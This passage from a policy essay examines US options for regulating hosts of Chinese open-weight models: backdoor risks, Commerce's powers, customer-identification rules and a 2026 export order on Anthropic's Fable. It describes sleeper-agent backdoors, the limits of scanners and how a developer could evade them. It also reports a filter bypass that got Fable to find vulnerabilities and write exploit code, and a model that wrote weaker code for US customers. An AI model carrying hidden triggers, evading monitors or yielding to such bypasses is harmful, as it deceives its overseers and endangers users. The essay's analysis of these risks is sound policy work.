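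K3's results mainly concern misuse, a risk that has since grown. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST considered the newest model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. In September, an American developer judged that model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been deemed too dangerous for general release.

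Other CAISI evaluations may matter to customers but have little to do with security. In a November 2025 test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on a capability comparison from April 2026.

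### Weakness and tampering

A model that is easy to hijack is a hazard whatever the reason, but the hijacking and jailbreak scores do not show that a developer tampered with its model. An attacker can exploit such a weakness without a secret trigger, and a company could produce it by spending less on safety training. GLM-5.2's benchmarks do not include a search for backdoors, and the assessment of K3 measured only hacking skill. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives CAISI's new name, lists "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems among the things the unit is to assess.

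A finding from October 2026 comes closer to what tampering might look like. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organization than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. A weakness that depends on the customer is more suspicious than a general one, but it does not establish intent. Models pick up many accidental associations from their training text, and one of them could have this effect. A reviewer would want to know whether other countries' names cause similar changes, whether models trained elsewhere behave the same way, and whether an attacker could reliably use the extra flaws.

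Even confirming that a model has a backdoor would not show who put it there. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution in several countries. This makes it easier for a single participant to insert a backdoor and harder to establish who is responsible. A host sued over a backdoor could blame the developer, a supplier of training data or whoever compressed the file. Strict liability would spare the customer that dispute by making the host pay no matter who was at fault.

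### Whether testing can find a backdoor

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-made backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10²⁵ sequences, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 300 million years to try them all. The trigger can also be ordinary text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour in a particular context, such as when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Such models, known as sleeper agents, pass standard safety evaluations.

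Researchers have therefore turned to examining the model's internals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the best available figures for Microsoft's scanner, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed output when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models trained to write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most of them.

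That is useful evidence for a host choosing which models to offer. Suppose one model in 100 has a simple backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 and never raises a false alarm, a model that passes has about a 1 in 800 chance of being backdoored. But a host could not base a guarantee on this number. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many. The researchers built the backdoors themselves, but a hostile developer could study a published scanner and train its model to evade it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the method offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary with context.

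*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another approach on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with a special deployment marker. The method's top-ranked candidate triggers were phrases about deployment, the right subject, but none of them set off the behaviour. A reviewer with this result would have good reason to investigate further, but no proof of a backdoor. A host would then have to decide whether to withdraw a popular model on suspicion.

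Detection while the model is running may suit hosts better. In controlled experiments, simple probes that read a model's internal activity detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, and using them did not require knowing the trigger. A host can use such probes because it runs the model and can read its internal activity, which a customer who receives only text cannot do. Specialised retraining has also removed backdoors from some test models, but a host that retrained K3 would no longer be serving the file that Moonshot published.

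A host could therefore promise to scan its models, monitor them for signs of defection and withdraw any that look suspicious. These steps would reduce the risk, and an auditor could verify that the host had taken them. But current methods cannot establish that K3 contains no backdoor, so a host would have no basis for promising that.

### Commerce's supply-chain powers and the Kaspersky case

Axios reports that the Commerce Department was working on a different approach in 2025. It circulated draft rules within the administration that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. Those drafts are not public either, but the powers themselves are, and the department can use them without proof that anyone tampered with a model.

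The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the government to block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign person has an interest, if the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. In May 2019, President Trump declared such an emergency over communications technology in Executive Order 13873 and gave the commerce secretary power to act on it. The order covers buying, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in and using technology, so it could apply to a host as well as to a developer.

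Commerce must then establish that the technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, such as a risk of sabotage or a risk to national security. China is on the list of adversaries. Commerce consults other agencies, makes an initial finding and gives the companies 30 days to object or propose remedies. After consulting the agencies again, it can allow the transaction, prohibit it or allow it with conditions.

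Commerce first used this procedure to prohibit a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Its final determination relied mostly on what the Russian government could do. The government could compel Kaspersky to cooperate, and Kaspersky's software had deep access to customers' computers, sent data back to the company and installed updates from it. Commerce did not need to show that Kaspersky had planted malicious code. The company offered to let an independent party verify its products, but Commerce concluded that no such safeguard would be enough.

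Kaspersky had to stop signing up American customers on July 20, 2024, and stop sending them updates on September 29. Resellers and companies that built the software into their own products also had to stop selling it on September 29. Ordinary customers had no legal duty to switch, but Commerce urged them to and warned that they would keep the software at their own risk. In practice they had about 100 days to find a replacement, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Kaspersky moved many of them to another company's product, UltraAV, which in some cases appeared on their computers even though they hadn't installed it.

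The same approach would not work as well against K3. Downloaded weights send nothing back to Moonshot and need no updates, so every existing copy would keep working if Commerce cut off the developer. To have any effect, Commerce would have to prohibit American hosts from serving the model, much as it stopped Kaspersky's resellers. The hosts' customers would then lose the service at the deadline and would have no old copy to use unless they ran the model themselves.

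Hosts would also have a better case than Kaspersky for being allowed to keep operating under conditions. Moscow could give orders to the company that ran Kaspersky's software, but Beijing has no comparable authority over an American host, and the weights do not change after the host downloads them. Commerce could require hosts to verify files, run scans and limit what they send to the developer. These requirements would be the nearest legal equivalent to the White House's guarantee, but hosts would have to complete a list of checks rather than promise a result. The weights could still have contained a backdoor when Moonshot published them.

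Commerce can also regulate a whole class of products, as it did in January 2025 for Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Carmakers must declare that their vehicles comply. A similar rule for AI could require each host to declare where its models came from. That would be difficult because country-of-origin labels can hide what a model was built from (Townsend, 2026, *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*).

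Hosts could challenge such a rule in court. The 1977 law does not allow the president to regulate the exchange of "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020 Commerce tried to use the emergency powers to stop American companies from providing internet hosting and other services to TikTok, and federal judges blocked it partly because of this exception. It is unsettled whether published weights count as informational materials. A host could argue that they are a published file, while the government could answer that they work more like software. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. That law banned hosting the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

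### What Washington has adopted and dropped

K3's release brought the dropped ideas back. The immediate complaint was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, lists sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers as the main options under discussion.

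Sanctions typically freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Sanctions on Moonshot would rule out the agreement that K3's licence requires of large hosts. The government would have to decide whether a small host running the free weights was dealing in Moonshot's property.

The trade blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List. It mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and downloading the company's weights sends it nothing. Listing Moonshot would therefore not by itself oblige anyone to stop serving K3, although Axios described listing as effectively cutting off US access. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Amazon still added Zhipu's GLM to its Bedrock service in February 2026. Listing Moonshot might deter cautious hosts, and it would complicate any deal that involved sharing American technology.

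A ban on cloud companies dealing with the developers would affect hyperscalers most, because they need an agreement with those developers. None of the three options would have required hosts to better protect their customers' prompts.

After objections from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. Another Decoder report, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, said the White House preferred banning particular models to a general ban. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* had called it all but certain that some Chinese companies would go on the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that this had not happened by mid-October and that Chinese open models were still legal to sell. Washington had announced no hosting rule by early December.

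| Measure | Effect on a US host of Chinese models | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House order on guarantees (2025) | Guarantee security and accept liability | Dropped |
| Commerce's supply-chain rules (2025) | Unknown, possibly a prohibition or conditions | Dropped |
| Sanctions on developers (2026) | No contracts or payments, perhaps no use | Set aside after objections |
| New Entity List entries (2025 and 2026) | Limits on what it sends to the developer | None by mid-October |
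| Ban on cloud companies dealing with developers (2026) | No agreement with Moonshot | Set aside after objections |
| Advisory on distillation | No duty | Issued in September 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Loss of federal sales | Introduced on October 1, 2026 |
| Defence bill, section 1651 | Loss of defence sales | Senate proposal in October 2026 |
| Rule on chips and remote access | None on serving Chinese models in the US | Issued in November 2026 |

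The measures the government did adopt concern other problems. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued in September, accuses six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. According to the advisory, the extraction runs through cloud providers and third-party aggregators, which pass on requests much as routers do. The advisory recommends defences but does not tell anyone to stop hosting Chinese models.

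The November rule is about foreign access to American hardware. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more. It also limits remote use of advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

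Hosts could feel restrictions soonest through government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would have the Defense Department prohibit models from developers including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging, so it could exclude the Nvidia models built on Qwen. Zhou expects such rules to discourage companies that sell to the government from using Chinese models in their other business too.

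Congress is also pressuring private buyers. For its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee demanded documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. The committees compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to remove. Their recommendations include building an American alternative and tracking which models companies run.

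## The 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies, which would have required them to verify who their customers are and keep a record, as banks must. None of the measures that Washington later considered against Chinese models would have made hosts identify their users. Commerce never finished the rule, but the draft is the most detailed American text on identity checks for computing, and to write it Commerce had to decide what counts as a cloud service.

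### What Commerce proposed

On his last full day in office in January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could catch up. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement that the companies report foreigners who train large models. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed a rule combining both requirements.

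The draft applied to "infrastructure as a service", the renting out of basic computing resources, such as processing and storage, on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". It covered free trials and American companies that resold other companies' servers, but not foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

The proposal required each company to have a written programme for identifying customers. The company had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. If the customer was a business, the company also had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of that business or substantially controlled it. It had to verify all this before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. Commerce left out national identification numbers because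 it considered them too burdensome to check.

The proposal did not require Americans to be verified. But a company would have had to use reasonable diligence to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American, so some Americans would probably have had to prove that they were American.

Under the proposal, companies would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. They would also have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account they could not verify, and how to help a legitimate customer who failed the check. Foreign resellers would have to run equivalent programmes, and the American supplier would have to drop any reseller that did not fix its failings within 30 days. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

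Under a separate duty to report training runs, a cloud company would have had 15 days to tell Commerce once it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer's purchase could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in hacking. The report would have named the customer, estimated the number of computing operations, given the training dates and described how the customer protected the finished weights. Commerce put off setting the technical threshold, and *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, warned that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model. "Training" meant any process by which a model learns from data, so fine-tuning a very large open model might have counted, but running one would not have.

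A company could have avoided the identity checks, though not the training reports, by satisfying Commerce that it had a good programme for deterring abuse. It would have had to list warning signs, watch for and respond to them, train its staff and supervise its resellers. Commerce would also have considered how far the company cooperated with the police. This exemption was the closest thing in the draft to a host review, because Commerce would have judged how the company ran its service.

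Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services, and would cost between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The department considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could do serious damage through them too.

### Whether the rule would have covered a host

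The small software firm that sends its code to K3 through a host picks a model from the host's menu and sends text. It cannot install an operating system, upload a program or change the serving software, because the host chose all the software beforehand. Under the definition's wording, the firm is not running software that is "not predefined", so the host is not selling infrastructure.

A host that sold only a model's answers would probably have been outside the rule, though Commerce could have argued otherwise. In explaining the definition, its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it included every service in which customers pay a third party for access to hardware they do not control. The bureau's examples were content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, whose customers mostly don't run their own software either. By that logic, selling answers from a model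 on a shared chip might also have counted. But the explanation was not the rule itself, and a court would probably have started with the definition.

Many hosts sell other things as well, and the result could differ between two products from the same company.

| What the customer buys | Can it run its own software? | Would the 2024 draft have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| A rented server with AI chips | Yes | Yes |
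| A reserved machine on which it installs its own model and software | Yes | Yes |
| Its own fine-tuned weights, run by the host's software | Partly | Unclear |
| Answers from a preloaded model, plus a workspace that runs the customer's code | Yes, in the workspace | Probably, for the workspace |
| Answers from a preloaded model | No | Probably not |
| Access to several hosts through a router | No | Probably not |

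The proposal would have left the same gap when a company rented chips to a foreign host. The company would have had to identify the host, but nobody would have had to identify the host's customers, because the host sells answers rather than infrastructure and so would not have counted as a reseller. An American cloud company would have had to identify and keep a record of a foreigner who rented a B300 server for a day to run K3, but a host would probably not have had to identify a foreigner who bought K3's answers by the token.

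### What became of it

The consultation closed on April 29, 2024. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no later step, and AGORA's, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, records the rule as proposed and not enacted. The government has since repealed Biden's order, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes, so the training reports have lost their original basis. The repeal did not affect Trump's 2021 order, so Commerce could in principle return to the identity checks.

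Washington has instead concentrated on Chinese companies' access to American chips. In May 2025 Commerce warned that providing cloud services to train or run models for companies headquartered in China might require a licence if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Kharon, a commercial data firm. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology. At the time, Commerce did not treat cloud services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains.

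The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids that difficulty by regulating the chips. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires these data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure for chips. That is about 330 B200 chips, or 20 times the minimum needed to run K3. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

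This customer check is in force, but it is much narrower than the 2024 draft. It depends on where a corporate customer has its headquarters, and its stated purpose is to stop companies in certain countries from training advanced models. It does not target individual hackers who buy a few dollars' worth of tokens.

### California's rule for computing clusters

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models that included a different kind of customer check. Most of the bill dealt with developers, but one section covered companies that operate computing clusters, which it defined as machines on a fast network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 44,000 B200 chips at 16-bit precision.

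When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down anything the customer was training or running. Unlike the federal draft, the bill treated Americans and foreigners the same.

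The bill would have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The 16 B200 chips that can hold K3 would need about 88 years at full theoretical speed to perform that many operations. A very large host might still have met the threshold as a customer of a cloud company, because the requirement depended on what the machines could do, not what the customer used them for. But the cloud company would have identified the host, not the people sending it prompts.

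Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had made a broader case for KYC checks, proposing that the government require them of companies that supply computing power for advanced AI. One weakness of export controls, they argued, is that a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. A cloud company keeps the chip, can measure how much computing a customer uses, and can cut the customer off at any time. A government could therefore restrict particular customers or amounts of computing instead of blocking sales to whole countries. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to leave ordinary developers alone.

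Heim and colleagues extended the argument in 2024, describing four jobs for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They also argued that a cloud company can often tell training from inference, and measure how much computing a job used, without reading the customer's data. This makes some oversight possible with a modest loss of privacy.

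Ansari argues that the case for identifying customers also applies to inference, since many of the same companies serve models and could verify and record those customers too. He notes that the existing training-compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Biden's repealed order do not cover inference. A rule for hosts would need its own threshold.

A training threshold would be useless for that purpose. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 208 billion operations, so a customer would have to buy about 480 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Even if all of these were input tokens at K3's usual price of $3 per million, they would cost more than $1.4 billion. Someone who wants help breaking into a company needs a tiny fraction of that many tokens, and so does a student writing an essay. Although the amount of computing can help a cloud company identify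 customers training frontier models, a host can't use it to tell which of its customers are criminals.

Hosts have an advantage over companies that only rent out chips because they process readable prompts, so they can look at what a customer asks for as well as how much it buys. The checkpoint argument for inference therefore depends more on monitoring customers' activity than the original argument did, which makes it worse for privacy.

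Checking large numbers of customers would also be difficult. Commerce estimated that identifying, verifying and recording a customer would take an employee 20 minutes on average. A host with 50,000 new foreign accounts a year would need about 16,700 hours, or the work of eight full-time employees, and many of those customers might spend only a few dollars. Automated checks would be cheaper but would make it easier to reject honest customers by mistake.

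### What a host can do with a verified identity

An identity check is only useful if the host acts on the result. At sign-up, a host can refuse people on government sanctions lists and those it has already banned. Without a verified identity, a banned customer can be hard to tell from a new one.

A host can also set limits by customer. It might let anyone use small models or buy a few dollars' worth of tokens, but ask for identification before selling large volumes or access to its most capable models. Verification can expand access too. A closed model refused to help Hugging Face's defenders during the July intrusion, but a host that had already verified them could have applied looser filters to their account.

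Records let investigators connect events that looked unrelated at the time, such as several accounts sharing a payment card. They are much less useful if the host deletes every prompt, but the host could keep only the prompts its filters flag.

A host that notices suspicious activity can report the customer to the police, warn the victims or suspend the account. The 2024 draft's list of suitable responses ranged from contacting the customer to closing the account, and included doing nothing if the circumstances justified it. Hosts need the option to do nothing because most alarms would be false. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, 10 of them criminals, and its filter flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9 criminals and about 1,000 innocent customers. Automatically suspending every flagged customer would be unfair, and reporting them all would overwhelm the police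 with useless tips.

If a host's only customer is a router, the router has to identify the users and the host has to do most of the monitoring, so they need a way to match a suspicious prompt to a person. Commerce's draft let an American reseller adopt its supplier's identification programme by agreement. A similar arrangement could work for routers if the router could tell the host which requests came from the same customer, without necessarily revealing the customer's name.

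### How much misuse passes through hosts

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

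The warning supports some kind of action on access to models, but it doesn't show that checks by hosts would have stopped these attacks. An attacker using a cheap open model might pay a host to run it or run it on a private machine, and a host's checks would apply only in the first case. Resold access is a problem for identity checks in particular, since the verified person may be a reseller or someone whose account was stolen, rather than the attacker. It is also unclear whether any host was involved in the DeepSeek-powered break-ins at South Korean banks.

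There is no good public estimate of how much abuse passes through commercial hosts of open models. The developers of closed models publish more about misuse, and their reports show what a company can achieve by monitoring its own service. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to target about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic found the group through suspicious activity rather than a failed identity check, which suggests that monitoring may matter more than verifying customers' identities.

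Counts of banned accounts wouldn't settle the matter either, because they depend on how hard a company looks as well as how much abuse there is. A host that deletes prompts immediately may find almost no abuse. A regulator would learn more from a sample of investigated attacks showing whether each attacker used a host, rented chips or their own hardware.

In 2024, the Commerce Department wrote that it could not say with certainty how many attacks used cloud services and that it lacked the data to put a value on the proposed rule's benefits. Some companies that commented on an earlier version doubted that the rule would have many benefits, because skilled attackers would get past identity checks. Commerce proposed the rule anyway because the president's orders required it to, and because it considered the potential damage from attacks using cloud services very large.

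### Whether malicious users would just go elsewhere

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, gives the most developed version of the displacement objection. He argues that if a government restricts access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, users move to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation, and nobody sees activity that could have been audited. He points to the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips around US export controls, and to a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

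Both examples show people working around prohibitions. A KYC check is milder than a prohibition, since an honest customer can pass it. The survey is still a useful warning, because those employees were mostly not criminals but people who wanted a convenient tool. Some honest customers would similarly leave a host to avoid a tedious identity check.

The objection is stronger for criminals using open models than for those using closed ones. Someone banned by one K3 host can try to get the same model from a competitor, which someone banned by OpenAI can't do. If only American hosts had to check identities, customers could buy access to the same model abroad. Criminals could also afford to run K3 privately for a short attack, since renting a server costs about $2,100 a day. Ansari found that none of the 20 mechanisms in his survey was adequate against a government that runs the model on its own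 machines.

An identity check can be useful even if a determined attacker can get past it. Many attackers are less determined. The UK warning describes people choosing cheap models and cut-price access, which suggests that cost matters to them, and some may lack the skill to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model across several machines. When attackers have to move to a new service, defenders gain time to patch their systems. Each move also leaves records at the old service and perhaps at the new one.

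This reply is more convincing if the government requires customer checks both at hosts and at companies that rent out chips. An attacker who leaves a host and rents American chips to run K3 would then come under the kind of rule that Commerce drafted in 2024. A rule on hosts alone would let anybody rent chips, and the 2024 draft would not have covered hosts. Covering both would still miss foreign companies and privately owned hardware, but using those takes more money, planning or trust in strangers.

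Displacement also has a drawback that the reply tends to leave out. When a suspicious customer leaves, the host can no longer see what that person is doing or warn the intended victims. Strict identification at sign-up might drive away some people the host could have caught by monitoring their requests. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity visible, but not the activity of people determined to avoid oversight. For most hosts, light checks at sign-up and closer checks for high volumes or suspicious requests would probably do more good than strictly identifying every customer at the start.

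### Privacy and people without accepted papers

A cloud company that verifies a customer before a training run learns who is training a model, but a host that verifies its customers can attach a name to every question they ask, including questions about their health, legal troubles or employer's misconduct. Ansari notes that privacy objections are therefore stronger for inference than for training. Some people would stop asking such questions even if no official ever looked at the records.

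The records would also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. The rule could therefore create a new security risk at every host, and small hosts may be the least able to protect the records. The 2024 draft required hosts to encrypt the records or protect them in a similar way, and to limit access to employees who needed it. A host could reduce the risk further by having a specialist company confirm customers' identities so that the host never receives the documents, but thieves would then target the specialist.

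The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people lack official proof of identity, and many others have documents that a foreign company's software won't accept. Refugees may be unable to renew a passport, and a dissident may have good reason not to send one to a company that responds to government requests. Companies already impose identity checks even where the law doesn't require them. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking business customers for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models.

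The draft would have helped some of these people by allowing methods other than documents, such as checking an address or a payment account against other records, and by requiring each company to plan for legitimate customers who failed the checks. But a company facing large fines for mistakes has little reason to spend an hour on an unusual applicant who will buy $5 worth of tokens. Unless the rule also penalised wrongful refusals, or let people use a basic service without identity documents, many hosts would probably turn such customers away.

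Hosts would have to check Americans' identities even if the rule covered only foreigners, because they must first find out which customers are American. A payment card or an internet address doesn't establish that. Nationality checks became an issue again in 2026 with an export order on Anthropic's hosted models.

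## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's hosted models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two models that Anthropic sold access to over the internet. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both models were closed, so the case is only partly relevant to hosts of open-weight models. It is still the clearest American example of a government making a company control access to a hosted model by nationality. It also raised the question of whether selling a model's answers to a foreigner legally counts as an export, which matters to every host.

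### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strict filters against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters, and only a small group of organisations doing defensive security work could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

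At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. The term includes anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff as well as its overseas customers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By midnight the company had disabled both models worldwide, while its other models stayed available.

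The two sides disagree about how serious Amazon's discovery was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

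If that is right, foreigners could have got the same help from an open-weight model throughout the shutdown. But Anthropic had an interest in the finding, and its tests covered only what Amazon had reported, not what a determined attacker might have done with the same technique. Four House members had already asked Lutnick on June 18 whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said other agencies had not reviewed it because the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

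Some of the customers who lost access were American. Legion LegalTech, which employs developers in Canada, was building Fable into its legal drafting and case-management software, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company sued the government on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed to check their own users' nationality.

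Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

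By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to give the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, warn it promptly of serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the company had done about access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's list of changes does not include a nationality check. The order singled out foreigners because export law is about foreigners, but an American criminal could also have used the bypass, and the published remedy changed what Fable would do for all users.

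### What carries over to other hosts

The order worked within hours because one company controlled access to every copy of Fable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold the model through their clouds, and they had to wait for Anthropic to restore it. By contrast, Moonshot cannot withdraw K3's weights, and a letter to one host would bind only that host. Customers who reach K3 through a router might not notice that one host had stopped serving it.

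A nationality rule would be harder on a small host than it was on Anthropic. Even Anthropic, which investors valued at more than $900 billion, had no suitable nationality check ready, but it could keep selling its older models. A small host that relies on routers may know even less about its users, and if K3 is its main product, an order with immediate effect could put it out of business. With several months' notice, it could build identity checks like those in the 2024 cloud proposal. Hyperscalers would find this easier because many of their customers are companies with contracts and existing accounts.

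The episode is much weaker evidence about security reviews, because the public dispute was about Fable's safeguards, not how Anthropic protected its servers or its customers' prompts. Anthropic could also fix those safeguards once for everybody. With K3, each host would have to add its own filter, and a customer who disliked the filter could move to a host without one.

There was an early sign that customers might be moving to competitors. Zhipu launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers cannot rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. But the rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many customers left, and Fable was offline for less than three weeks.

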